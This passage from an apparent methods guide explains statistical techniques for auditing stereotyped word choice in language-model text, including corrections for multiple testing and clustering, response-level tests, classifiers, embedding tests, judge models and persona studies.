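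False discovery rate control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the words that pass, so an analyst who accepts a rate of 5% expects at most about one in twenty of the reported words to be a mistake. The usual version is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Calculate a p-value for every word and sort the words from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Multiply each word's rank by 0.05/2,000 to get its threshold.
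3. Find the last word on the list whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Accept that word and every word above it.

Whether a word passes this procedure depends on the other words tested. "Supportive" has a p-value of about 0.0024, so it can pass only if at least 97 words pass in total. If the researcher forgets to remove pronouns and names, their tiny p-values will make the threshold more lenient for every other word.

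A researcher can also reduce the number of tests. The audit's researcher listed the agentic and communal words before reading any profiles. If that list contained 20 words, the Bonferroni cut-off would be about 3.0, and "supportive" would just pass. A researcher can also use the first batch of profiles to find promising words, then test only those words in a new batch. For two words, the cut-off is about 2.2. A second batch is easy to get from a language model, but not from a fixed record such as Senate speeches. The second batch also gives a fairer estimate of the size of each difference, because words that stand out in one batch usually do so partly by luck.

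Studies differ in how strictly they handle the problem. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a study of feedback that models wrote on students' essays, kept words with z-scores beyond ±1.96 and at least 30 occurrences. A minimum count reduces the number of tests, but 5% of the remaining unaffected words will still pass the z-score threshold. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the words within each comparison. It did not correct across its nine subject areas and several models, so it treats patterns across areas as descriptive. The software library *evalci* (2026), which compares the scores of language models, corrects across every pairwise comparison so that users cannot correct only for the ones they choose to report.

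### Words that come in clusters

These corrections work only if the p-values are accurate. The log-odds z-score treats every word as independent evidence, but a profile that mentions Laura's supportive style once may well mention it again in the next sentence.

Suppose every profile containing "supportive" uses it three times. The 60 uses for women then come from 20 profiles, and the 30 uses for men come from 10. The odds ratio is still about 2, but the evidence is 30 profiles instead of 90 separate word choices. The variance of the log odds ratio becomes roughly 1/20 + 1/10 = 0.15, three times the earlier figure. The z-score falls from about 3.0 to about 1.8, below even the uncorrected cut-off.

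Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, have argued about this assumption for decades. *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) addresses a different problem, which is that tests based on the normal distribution work badly for rare words. If a word appears on average 0.1 times in 100 words of text, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 words is 9.5%, but the normal approximation gives 0.22%. This makes a single appearance look about 40 times less likely than it is.

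Dunning proposed a log-likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the counts fit one shared rate with how well they fit a separate rate for each group. Its statistic is

G² = 2 Σ O log(O/E)

where O is each observed count, E is the count expected if both groups had the same rate, and Σ adds the results. For "supportive", the observed counts are 60 and 30 and the expected counts are both 45, so G² is about 10.2. This is equivalent to a z-score of 3.2, close to the log-odds result. Dunning acknowledged that neighbouring words are not independent, but argued that the dependence fades quickly with distance.

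*Language is never, ever, ever, random* (Kilgarriff, 2005) showed how much the dependence can matter. Kilgarriff randomly divided 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two collections of 410, so any difference between them was due to chance. He then measured how much each word's counts differed between the collections, using a statistic that averages 0.5 when words are independent. For the ten most common words, it averaged 18.76.

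*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) shows how one text can make a difference in word frequency appear significant. In British fiction, the name Matilda appeared 408 times in books by men and 169 times in books by women. A log-likelihood ratio test and a chi-squared test, which both treat words as independent, gave p-values below 0.0001. But all 408 uses by men came from a single book. A test that compared texts instead of words gave a p-value of 0.78.

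Common words can mislead in the same way. Male authors used "I" slightly more often than female authors (about 17,500 versus 16,900 times per million words). The difference was highly significant in the chi-squared test, but the text-level test gave a p-value of 0.52. An analyst who relied on the first result might have concluded that male narrators are more self-centred.

### Response-level tests

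A response-level test treats each response as one unit, however many times it repeats a word. The permutation test does this most directly. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, describes a version for collections of documents, which works as follows in the audit:

1. For each of the 400 profiles, record its length and how often it uses "supportive".
2. Calculate the difference between the women's and men's profiles, for example as a log odds ratio.
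3. Shuffle the gender labels, giving 200 profiles to each gender at random, and recalculate the difference.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times.
5. Work out how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

The shuffle keeps each profile intact, so it preserves any clustering. If every profile that uses "supportive" uses it three times, the p-value is about 0.09. If each of the 90 uses comes from a different profile, the p-value is about 0.0005, which is lower than in the word-level test. Response-level tests are therefore not always more conservative, because their p-values depend on how evenly a word is spread across profiles as well as on its total count.

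The bootstrap test also treats each response as a unit. The researcher draws 200 women's profiles at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, does the same for the men's profiles, and records the difference in the word's rate between the two groups. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference would vary from one sample to another. If women's profiles have the higher rate in nearly every repetition, chance is an unlikely explanation. The bootstrap also gives a confidence interval for the size of the difference.

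Lijffijt and colleagues checked whether tests for differences in word frequency give accurate p-values. They repeatedly split 400 fiction texts into two random halves and tested 3,302 words that appeared at least 50 times. Because the halves differed only by chance, an accurate test should produce p-values below 0.05 in 5% of splits, below 0.01 in 1%, and so on. The chi-squared test failed this check for 57.6% of the words and the log-likelihood ratio test for 65%. A t-test on the frequencies in each text, a rank-based test and the bootstrap failed for only 3.6% to 4.8%. When the researchers shuffled individual words instead of whole texts, the chi-squared and log-likelihood ratio tests no longer produced many misleadingly low p-values, so the errors came from the way words cluster within texts.

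For words that appear 20 to 50 times, the t-test and the rank-based test failed in nearly half of cases, and the bootstrap did best. This range includes the kind of descriptor that researchers want to study, such as "decisive", which appears 42 times in the audit.

Permutation tests assume that the groups' documents don't differ systematically in length, which is another reason to request the same length for every group. With N shuffles, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/(N + 1), so a word needs at least 79,999 shuffles to meet a Bonferroni threshold of 0.000025. The 9,999 repetitions suggested in the instructions for *Bootstrap Test*, software for comparing two collections of texts, are enough for one word but too few for 2,000 with a Bonferroni correction. Mildenberger saves time by running a small number of shuffles for every word and many more for the words that look promising.

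Another solution is to calculate z-scores for all 2,000 words after each shuffle and record only the largest, ignoring the sign. The value that this maximum exceeds in 5% of shuffles becomes the cut-off for the real data. Like Bonferroni, this controls the risk of any false positive across the whole list, but it needs only a few thousand shuffles. It also accounts for words that tend to appear together, such as "supportive" and "team".

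### Shared names and wordings

Even the responses in the audit are not fully independent. Twenty profiles describe Laura, and the model may associate that name with warmth for reasons unrelated to gender. Each wording of the request is also shared by 40 profiles, and a wording that mentions teamwork will probably lead the model to use "supportive" more often than other wordings do.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, discusses the same problem in tests of what models can do, where several questions may concern one passage of text. If s_ic is the score on item i in cluster c, s̄ is the average of all n scores and SE is the ordinary standard error, then the corrected version is

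SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

The sum covers every pair of different items i and j in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If items in a cluster tend to be above or below the average together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. On three published tests, the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster, so Miller warns against pooling them as if they were independent.

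*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. The paper addresses this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, instead of individual answers.

In the audit, names need different treatment from wordings because each name belongs to only one gender, so variation between names can look like a gender difference. A permutation test can account for this by shuffling the gender labels among the 20 names while keeping each name's 20 profiles together. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 names into two groups of ten, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.00001. With only five names per gender, there are 252 ways and the smallest p-value is about 0.008, so no word could remain significant after a Bonferroni correction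 for 2,000 tests, however many profiles the researcher collected.

Wordings are shared by both genders, which allows the researcher to pair them. For each wording, the researcher subtracts the rate of "supportive" in the men's profiles from the rate in the women's and then tests whether the average of the ten differences is zero. A request that elicits the word often for everyone no longer adds noise. In general, the variance of a paired difference is

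Var(F − M) = Var(F) + Var(M) − 2Cov(F, M)

where F and M are the rates for women and men under the same wording, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when both rates tend to rise and fall together. If F and M vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) used this design to study a model trained on medical notes. It inserted eight combinations of race and gender into the same 98 sentences and compared the probabilities of particular words within each sentence. All 17 significant differences survived a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

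A mixed model can handle names and wordings together. For "supportive", it might take this form:

log(expected uses) = log(length) + b₀ + b₁ × woman + name effect + wording effect + wording-by-gender effect

Here "woman" equals 1 for women's profiles and 0 for men's, b₀ sets the overall rate, and b₁ is the gender difference the researcher wants to estimate. The name and wording effects are random effects, so the model treats the chosen names and wordings as a sample from many possible ones and estimates how much they vary. The last term allows the gender difference to change with the wording. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends considering such a term whenever the condition of interest varies within a test item, as gender does within each wording.

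Accounting for clustering does not always overturn a result. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) first analysed 837 responses as if they were independent. Differences between prompts explained about 27% of the variation, and differences between the countries in the prompts explained about 19%. Mixed models that allowed for this clustering still supported the main finding.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a simple mixed model uses one estimate of variation for all clusters, even when some are much more uniform than others. Clustered standard errors don't assume equal variation. Neither method can make up for having very few clusters. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* advises researchers to treat results from fewer than about five clusters as descriptive,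 which would include an audit with two or three names per gender.

### Using the noise baseline

The audit's noise baseline is its second batch of 200 women's profiles, which uses ten other names. The most direct way to use it is to compare how often the words of interest appear in the two women's batches. If "supportive" appears 60 times in the first and 33 times in the second, those counts differ almost as much as the women's and men's counts do, and the researcher should doubt the gender difference whatever its z-score.

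The researcher can also use the baseline to check the test itself, by running the same analysis on the two batches and counting how many of the 2,000 words pass. With a cut-off of 1.96, a reliable test should pass about 100. If it passes 240, the standard errors are too small, and the researcher can raise the cut-off until only 100 words pass, perhaps to about 2.5. This is only a rough fix, because a single higher cut-off will be too lenient for words that cluster heavily and too strict for words that are evenly spread. A better option is to switch to a test that resamples whole names or responses, and check it against the baseline in the same way.

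### Effect size and significance

A z-score combines the size of a difference with the amount of data, so it is a poor measure of importance. Suppose a larger audit has 20,000 profiles per gender, and "supportive" appears 6,300 times for women and 6,000 times for men. The z-score is about 2.7, as far from zero as the score for "decisive" in the small audit. But the odds ratio is only 1.05, compared with 0.40 for "decisive", and few readers would notice a 5% difference in the use of one word.

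Kilgarriff concluded more broadly from his experiment that people never choose words at random, so two collections of text are never exactly alike, and a test with enough data will nearly always find a difference. Response-level tests correct the standard error, but with enough data they can still find trivial differences significant. This problem is especially relevant to language models because a researcher can always generate more text.

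Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, questions whether researchers can use significance tests to generalise from a collection of texts to a language. The objection is weaker for an audit, because the researcher draws repeated responses at random from a known model. It still applies to the names and wordings, which the researcher chooses by hand.

Mildenberger recommends using significance to decide which words to keep and effect size to rank them. For each word that passes, the researcher should report the rate in each group and the odds ratio with a confidence interval. In the audit, "supportive" appears 3.0 times per 1,000 words for women and 1.5 times for men. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 1.3 to 3.1 if all uses of the word were independent, and from about 0.9 to 4.3 if they came in groups of three.

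The wider interval includes no difference, but it also includes a fourfold difference, so a non-significant result here would not show that the model treats the genders alike. To support that claim, the researcher would have to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, for example odds ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, and then collect enough responses for the whole interval to fall within those limits. For a word as uncommon as "decisive", this could take thousands of profiles, so pooling it with related words may be more practical.

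## Measuring patterns across many words

A model can use more communal language for women without repeating any one communal word often enough for a single-word test to detect the pattern. One profile might call Laura warm, another caring, and a third kind. Researchers look for these patterns by combining the counts of related words, or by scoring whole sentences and responses.

### Pooling weak differences

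Suppose the researcher in the invented audit wrote down five communal words in advance: "warm", "caring", "kind", "helpful" and "friendly". Each appears 60 times in the women's profiles and 45 times in the men's. The log odds ratio for each word is about 0.29, with a variance of 1/60 + 1/45 = 0.039, which gives a z-score of about 1.5. None of the five words passes even the uncorrected cut-off of 1.96.

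Together, the five words appear 300 times for women and 225 times for men. The log odds ratio is still about 0.29, but the variance falls to 1/300 + 1/225 = 0.0078, and z rises to about 3.3. In general, pooling k equally common words with the same odds ratio multiplies z by √k, which is about 2.2 for five words.

This result is convincing only if the researcher fixed the list before seeing the data. Suppose the researcher starts with 40 words that could pass as communal, and the model uses each one equally often for both genders. By chance, about 20 will be more common in the women's profiles, with an average z-score of about 0.8. If the researcher keeps those 20 and drops the others, perhaps because the others now seem less communal, the pooled z-score is about 0.8 × √20 = 3.6. That would look like strong evidence of a pattern, although the data contain only noise. If researchers add words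 after reading the profiles, they need to test the longer list on a new batch of profiles.

Pooling also adds a new kind of clustering, because a profile that calls Laura warm may be more likely to call her caring too. The five words are therefore not independent evidence. If the counts for each pair of words have a correlation of 0.25 across profiles, the variance of the five-word total is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 times what it would be if the words were unrelated. The z-score then falls from 3.3 to about 2.3.

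A response-level test accounts for this correlation without having to estimate it. The researcher counts the communal words in each of the 400 profiles and runs a permutation test on these counts. The average is 1.5 for women and 1.1 for men. With the correlation above, the p-value would be about 0.02 instead of 0.001. As with single words, the researcher can also shuffle whole names and compare the total with the noise baseline.

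### Lexicon categories

A lexicon category is a list of words that an analyst counts together as one trait, such as the five words above. Wan and colleagues used nine such categories, including "agentic", "communal", "leadership" and "ability", in a preliminary test with 60 letters for Kelly and 60 for Joseph. They pooled words because there were too few letters to compare one word at a time.

Nine of the ten entries in their agentic list are also in their masculine list, so if both categories are more common in men's letters, that is closer to one finding than two. Some entries end in an asterisk and match any word that begins with the same letters, so "decisi*" covers both "decisive" and "decision", although only "decisive" is a descriptive word. "Kind" counts as communal even in "one of a kind".

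Pooling words can also hide differences. If "assertive" appears 20 times for women and 40 times for men, while "capable" appears 40 times for women and 20 times for men, an agentic category containing both has 60 uses for each gender. A very common word can also determine the result for a whole category. Analysts should report the count for each word alongside the total, and check whether the result holds without the most frequent word.

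A word list can also be unsuited to the texts, so a low score on a lexicon category may only mean that the model expresses a stereotype in other words. Cheng and colleagues counted words from lists of stereotypes of Black and White people that students had produced for a study by Ghavami and Peplau. In GPT-3.5's personas, words from the list for Black people were more common in descriptions of White people than in descriptions of Black people. The model never used words such as "criminal" or "lazy", and it applied complimentary words from the list, such as "tall" and "athletic", to White people too. The count also missed the references to resilience in personas of Black women.

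### Sentence classifiers

A sentence classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort sentences into categories. It can learn to label "she took charge of the project" as agentic even if none of those words is on a list of agentic words.

In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) built such a classifier for LABE, a test of whether models use different amounts of agentic language for different groups. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite sentences from Wikipedia biographies twice, once in agentic and once in communal language. Two native English speakers then labelled each rewrite as agentic, communal or neutral. Wan and Chang removed ambiguous sentences and chose the final labels mainly by majority vote, counting the style they had requested from GPT-3.5 as a third vote. This left 3,724 sentences. They trained a version of BERT on about 80% of them and kept 373 (199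 agentic and 174 communal) for the final test.

The table compares the methods on those 373 sentences. The rows for constant answers follow from the numbers of agentic and communal sentences.

| Method | Sentences labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Always answering "communal" | 46.65% |
| Word matching | 46.65% |
| Sentiment classifier | 52.28% |
| Always answering "agentic" | 53.35% |
| Earlier agency classifier, by Wan and colleagues | 66.49% |
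| LABE's classifier | 91.69% |

Word matching got the same score as labelling every sentence communal would have, and the same F1 score, a measure that also takes account of the type of error. The result therefore probably reflects a default answer for sentences without a clear match. The word lists could not label single sentences, but they might still be useful for comparing groups. A list that matches one sentence in twenty can reveal a difference across thousands of sentences if the matches are accurate.

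Wan and colleagues trained the earlier classifier on ChatGPT's rewrites of biographies. It scored about 90% on its own test set, but its accuracy fell to 66.49% on LABE's sentences. LABE's classifier could also lose accuracy on new material, because its training and test sentences both came from GPT-3.5's rewriting. GPT-3.5 was explicitly asked for agentic or communal language, so the contrast between the two may be sharper than in ordinary letters. The classifier also has no neutral option, so it must label a sentence such as "She joined the company in 2015" as either agentic or communal. An auditor using it should first have people label a few hundred sentences from the audited model's own responses and measure the classifier's accuracy on those.

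Errors affect a comparison differently depending on whether they are equally common for both groups. Let p be the true share of agentic sentences, a the share of agentic sentences that the classifier labels correctly, and c the share of communal sentences that it labels correctly. The share it reports as agentic is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

If a and c are the same for women and men, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (a + c − 1). Classifier errors then shrink any true gap but don't create one where none exists. With 91.69% accuracy on both kinds of sentence, the reported gap is about 83% of the true gap. With 66.49% accuracy, it is only about a third.

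A classifier can create a false gap between genders if its error rate differs between them. Suppose 70% of the sentences about each gender are agentic, but the classifier recognises 92% of the agentic sentences about men and only 87% of those about women. It will report a gap of 3.5 percentage points, compared with the gap of about 5 points that Wan and Chang measured in human-written biographies. Their training method reduces this risk. Each original sentence had both an agentic and a communal version, so the classifier could not learn from the labels alone that sentences about women tend to be communal. Auditors can test for the problem directly by swapping the names and pronouns in the audited sentences and checking whether the labels change.

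How researchers combine the labels also matters. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of essays that students wrote with AI assistance, used the LABE classifier to score each essay by the share of its sentences that were agentic. These scores can be used directly in a response-level test. Wan and Chang instead subtract the communal share from the agentic share. Since the two shares add up to 100%, a difference of 10 points on their scale is a difference of only 5 points in the share of agentic sentences. Their main measure of bias is the variance of this score across groups. Random variation alone will make that variance greater than zero, so it needs to be compared with a noise baseline.

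Sentiment classifiers label sentences as positive or negative, which makes them poor detectors of stereotypes. Calling Laura supportive and calling David decisive are both positive, so a sentiment score cannot separate the two descriptions. The classifier Wan and Chang tested did slightly worse at identifying agentic language than a program that always answers "agentic". Cheng and colleagues found that the average persona scored 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, even though the compliments differed by group. Sentiment scores are still useful for checking whether a model writes more negatively about one group.

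### Word-embedding association tests

Once an analyst has found the words that distinguish two groups' texts, a word embedding can help to show whether those words fit a stereotype. The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, relies on the fact that words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings. For each distinguishing word w, the analyst calculates

s(w) = average similarity of w to female names − average similarity of w to male names

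To calculate the WEAT score, the analyst averages s(w) over the words that distinguish the women's texts, subtracts the average for the words that distinguish the men's, and divides the result by the standard deviation of s(w) across all these words. A positive score means the women's words are more closely associated with female names than the men's words are. The analyst can replace the names with other pairs of lists, such as family words and career words.

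Wan and colleagues ran the test on the most distinctive nouns and adjectives in letters by ChatGPT and another model, Alpaca. They ran it with names and again with family and career words, and all eight scores were positive, ranging from 0.39 to 1.01. However, they first selected the words that fitted one of their nine lexicon categories, which made positive scores more likely. For example, "mother" and "father" were in the "personal" category and among the most distinctive nouns in ChatGPT's letters, but these words would lie close to female and male names whether or not the letters contained stereotypes.

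A fairer test would include every word that passes a response-level test, except names, pronouns and family terms, and compare the score with scores calculated after shuffling the gender labels. Even then, a positive score would show only that the words have gendered associations in the embedding's training text. It would not show how the model used them in a particular sentence. The result may also depend on the choice of embedding, as it did for Charlesworth and colleagues.

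*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) uses embeddings to measure whether a response deals with its topic or with the identity of the imagined speaker. The researchers collect texts that the model writes about a topic with no stated identity, and texts that it writes as a member of a group with no stated topic. The words that distinguish these two sets define the ends of a scale. The researchers then place responses that have both an identity and a topic on this scale, from 0 for responses that resemble the texts about the topic to 1 for those that resemble the texts written as a member of the group. In one example, GPT-4's responses about computers and electronics in the role of a nonbinary person focused on identity.

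This scale can detect a preoccupation with group identity that no list of traits would include. But both ends of the scale come from the model's own texts, so a high score does not show that the content matches a documented stereotype.

### Guessing the group from the text

An analyst can also remove the names, pronouns and labels and train a program to predict each text's group. If it predicts well on texts it wasn't trained on, the groups' texts must differ systematically, even if nobody knew in advance which words to look for. The analyst should first check how accurate the predictions could be without using the texts.

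Cheng and colleagues trained programs to tell each group's personas from those of all other groups. Average accuracy was 96% for GPT-4 personas and 92% for GPT-3.5 personas. These figures are less striking than they look, because a program that always answered "no" would be right 93% of the time when identifying one of 15 equally large groups, and 67% of the time when identifying one of three equally large gender groups.

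The baseline matters even more in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026), which replaced explicitly male terms with female ones in 8,992 human-written letters for applicants to a US medical residency programme. Its best program then guessed the applicant's gender correctly in 63% of letters. The paper describes this as well above chance, but 69% of the letters were for men, so always answering "male" would have been more accurate. There was still a weak signal, since the program correctly identified 40% of the women and 74% of the men, an average of 57%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

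Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each group, is a better measure when the groups differ in size. After Alexander and colleagues masked the words that seemed most revealing, the accuracy of a program based on Llama 2 rose from 61% to 69%, but its balanced accuracy fell to 50% because it had apparently started to answer "male" almost every time.

A program can also identify the group from text that contains no stereotype. The words that pointed towards men in these letters included "military" and "combat", which may be accurate descriptions if more of the male applicants had served in the armed forces. This explanation is weaker when a language model responds to matched prompts, because the imagined candidates have the same background. If a model gives only the men military careers, it has assigned them a different role than the women.

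Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) found in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* that near-synonyms can also reveal gender in German résumés. They combined 30 real job-matching profiles with 40 names and had several models write a résumé for every combination. They then removed the names, neutralised gendered job titles, and trained a program to guess whether each résumé was originally written for a man's or a woman's name. It was right for 82.5% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 87.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, since half the names were male.

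The most useful clue to gender was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau", which the researchers had merged into one form, and Gemini more often used "Profi". Leininger and colleagues also counted words from established agentic and communal lists and found no consistent gender difference across the models. The choice of noun could still let a hiring system recover an applicant's gender, but it does not attribute different traits to women and men, because all of these nouns describe someone as skilled.

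Leininger and colleagues used the same method to compare German and Turkish names, and the program's guesses were close to chance for both models. This suggests that any difference in single words was small or rare, but the program ignored word order, so it could have missed differences in phrasing.

A program can also use clues that have even less to do with stereotypes, such as a pronoun the analyst forgot to remove, a difference in length, or words that a label in the prompt naturally calls for, like "heritage". It can also learn to recognise a particular name's profiles instead of a gender. In the invented audit, the researcher should therefore keep all of Laura's profiles together, in either the training set or the test set. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang treat the ability to tell groups apart as necessary but not sufficient for caricature. It isn't sufficient for a stereotype either, so the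 analyst still has to examine the words behind the program's guesses.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of word frequencies are. If P(w) and Q(w) are a word's shares of the women's and men's texts, and M(w) is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

The result is 0 if both groups use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. Each word contributes separately to the total, so an analyst can also rank words by their contribution. Cheng and colleagues checked their list of distinguishing words against such a ranking and found considerable overlap. They note that the method does not provide a comparable measure of statistical significance. The overlap is weaker evidence than results from a new batch of personas would be, because both rankings use the same word counts.

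As a single score, the divergence can overlook a clear pattern. In the audit, each of the five communal words contributes about 0.00004, or 0.0002 in total. But random variation in the frequencies of 2,000 words also adds to the score. When the two groups have equally long texts, the divergence is proportional to the log-likelihood ratio statistic G² for the whole vocabulary. If the words were independent and neither gender's profiles differed, the expected divergence would be roughly

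(2,000 − 1) / (2 × 40,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.036

The communal words' contribution is less than 1% of this, even though the pooled test gave a z-score of 3.3. The expected value also falls as the texts get longer, so an analyst should not compare raw divergences between studies of different sizes. Shuffling the gender labels across responses shows the value to expect by chance.

Names, pronouns, differences in topic and stereotypes can all contribute to a large divergence, so the measure is better suited to deciding where to look than to identifying a stereotype.

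### Judge models

A judge model is a language model that rates or compares another model's responses. Unlike a word count, it can account for negation and context and rate qualities that are hard to capture in a word list, such as how affectionate a message sounds. OpenAI has used a judge model to look for stereotypes in real conversations.

Pauli and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare messages and arguments that other models had written for a female or male recipient. GPT-4o scored each pair from −3 to 3 in 19 categories, including communal and agentic language, politeness and directness. A positive score meant that the first text had more of the quality.

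Judge models may favour whichever text they read first, so the researchers had GPT-4o score every pair twice, in both orders. They then calculated

score = ½ × (first score − second score)

Suppose a judge scores how much more communal the first of two responses is than the second, but adds 0.5 to whichever comes first. If the response for a woman is actually 1 point more communal than the other, the judge gives 1.5 when her response comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. Half the difference between these scores is 1, the true gap, because subtracting one score from the other removes the added 0.5.

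For each category, Pauli and colleagues averaged the scores and used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether they were centred on zero. This test works at the response level and uses the pairing of the prompts. The 19 categories overlap. A warm message is likely to score highly for communal language, affection and attention to relationships, so three significant results may reflect one difference. Pauli and colleagues also summed the absolute values of the 19 averages to measure each model's overall gender gap, but random variation makes this total positive even when no real difference exists.

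A more serious problem is that the judge may have learned the same stereotypes as the models it evaluates. For example, it may rate a message containing "sister" as warmer than an identical one containing "brother". To check for this, Pauli and colleagues replaced gendered terms in the responses with neutral ones and had the judge score them again. The correlation between the average scores in the 19 categories before and after the change was 0.991 for messages and 0.987 for arguments, so the gendered terms had little influence on which categories showed the largest differences.

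These correlations compare only the order of the categories, so the correlation would still have been 1 if neutralising the terms had halved every difference. An auditor should therefore also report how much the size of each difference changes. Neutralising obvious terms may not completely hide the recipient's gender, since other wording can reveal it.

Another way to check the judge is to give it matched texts. In the audit, the researcher could take one profile, make a copy that replaces Laura with David and changes the pronouns, and have the judge rate both. Since the two texts describe the person in the same words, any consistent difference in the ratings must come from the judge.

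Neither check shows whether the judge understands "communal" as people do. Pauli and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, whose results correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.852 and 0.814. They also asked people which text in each pair seemed warmer or more direct, using two broad groups of categories instead of all 19. People chose the responses for women as warmer and those for men as more direct significantly more often than the reverse. The researchers ran these checks only on responses from Llama 3.3 70B, so the checks are weaker evidence that the judge's ratings of the other 12 models are reliable.

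## Personas and stories written for a stated group

The most direct way to learn which descriptors a model attaches to a group is to ask it to describe a member of that group. Cheng and colleagues introduced this approach in *Marked Personas*, and later studies have extended it to newer models, other languages and longer texts. The differences between groups are large, but some may simply be a response to the prompt, which explicitly names the group.

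### Distinctive words in the personas

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated 2,700 personas covering every combination of five races or ethnicities with "man", "woman" or "nonbinary person". In one GPT-4 persona, a White man looks in a mirror and notes his pale skin, light blue eyes and need for sunscreen. In another, an Asian woman has eyes that "hold the stories and secrets of my ancestry" and a petite frame that lets her pass through life unnoticed.

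Cheng and colleagues counted a word as distinctive if its log-odds z-score against the unmarked group was above 1.96. The unmarked group was White people for race and men for gender, and a combined group such as Black women was compared with both. The table lists a selection of the distinctive words, leaving out group labels, pronouns and clothing.

| Group | Both models | GPT-4 only | GPT-3.5 only |
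|---|---|---|---|
| Black | strong, strength, powerful, beautiful, community | resilience, wisdom, creativity | resilient, leader, determined, justice |
| Asian | petite, smooth, almond-shaped, heritage | delicate, silky, modern | culture, traditional |
| Middle Eastern | religious, faith, traditional, culture | modest, ancient, wisdom | family, heritage |
| Latine | vibrant, passionate, proud, family, dancing | warm, lively, resilience | food, traditions |
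| Women | petite, delicate, beautiful, graceful, resilient | elegant, soft, radiant | independent, capable, bold |
| Nonbinary people | identity, norms, expectations, authentic | journey, fluidity, defy | creative, inclusive, advocate |

White personas stood out mainly for words about colouring, such as "blue", "fair" and "pale", and personas of men stood out mainly for words such as "beard", "tall" and "muscular". GPT-3.5's list for White people also included "good", and its list for men included "friendly" and "easygoing".

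Many of the words are compliments, but Cheng and colleagues object to them for the same reason they object to "resilience" for Black women. The personas always portray Middle Eastern people as religious and nonbinary people as preoccupied with gender. The researchers link "vibrant", "curves" and "rhythm", which distinguished GPT-4's personas of Latina women, to tropicalism, a media trope that associates Latina women with bright colours, dance music and sexuality. Training may explain why the words are so favourable. In published instructions, OpenAI asked people rating an earlier model's responses whether each response denigrated a protected class, and a flattering stereotype doesn't obviously do so. Cheng and colleagues could not check this explanation because OpenAI had not disclosed how it reduced bias in the models they tested.

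The main text of the study describes no correction for multiple testing, so some of the words probably passed the significance test by chance. GPT-4's list for Middle Eastern people includes "the" and "by", and its list for Black people includes "of" and "that". More reassuringly, 9 of the 19 words that distinguished GPT-3.5's Black personas also distinguished GPT-4's, far more than chance would produce. Both models came from OpenAI and received the same prompts, so the prompts may have contributed to this agreement. The pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to OpenAI's models, though, since Lutz and colleagues later found the same themes of resilience, heritage, religion and gender identity in five models from other developers.

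The evidence is weaker for combined groups. Apart from labels and pronouns, "vibrant" is the only word that distinguished Latina women in both models, so the finding about curves and rhythm depends mostly on GPT-4. "Beautiful" and "strength" distinguished Black women in both models, while "resilience" did so only in GPT-4 and "resilient" only in GPT-3.5. Counting those two as one word would strengthen the evidence of a link between Black women and resilience.

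### Comparison with human descriptions

People might use the same words as a language model if given the same request. To test this, Cheng and colleagues used descriptions that Kambhatla and colleagues had collected from Black and White Americans. The participants described themselves as they were and as they imagined they would be if they belonged to the other race. Cheng and colleagues calculated what share of the words in each text came from Ghavami and Peplau's lists of stereotypes about Black and White people.

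The models' personas contained a larger share of listed words than the human descriptions did, but people used a wider range of those words, and the models used only the ones that seem complimentary. A higher share does not necessarily mean stronger stereotyping, because "tall" and "athletic" are both on the list for Black people and the models wrote a great deal about bodies. They could therefore score highly even if they described everyone the same way.

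This probably explains the earlier finding that GPT-3.5 used words from the Black list more often for White people. One of its White personas begins, "A white man is generally tall and athletic". ChatGPT, a related model, showed the same reversal, but in GPT-4's personas each list matched its own group better.

If training has discouraged a model from using the insults on a list, the score may reflect little more than words for height and build. A fixed lexicon therefore works best alongside an open search like the one that produced the table above.

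In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models portray a group the way its members do or the way outsiders do. They had four models, including GPT-4, take on 16 identities and answer questions such as "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" They also collected answers from 3,200 people, some writing as members of a group and others imitating its members.

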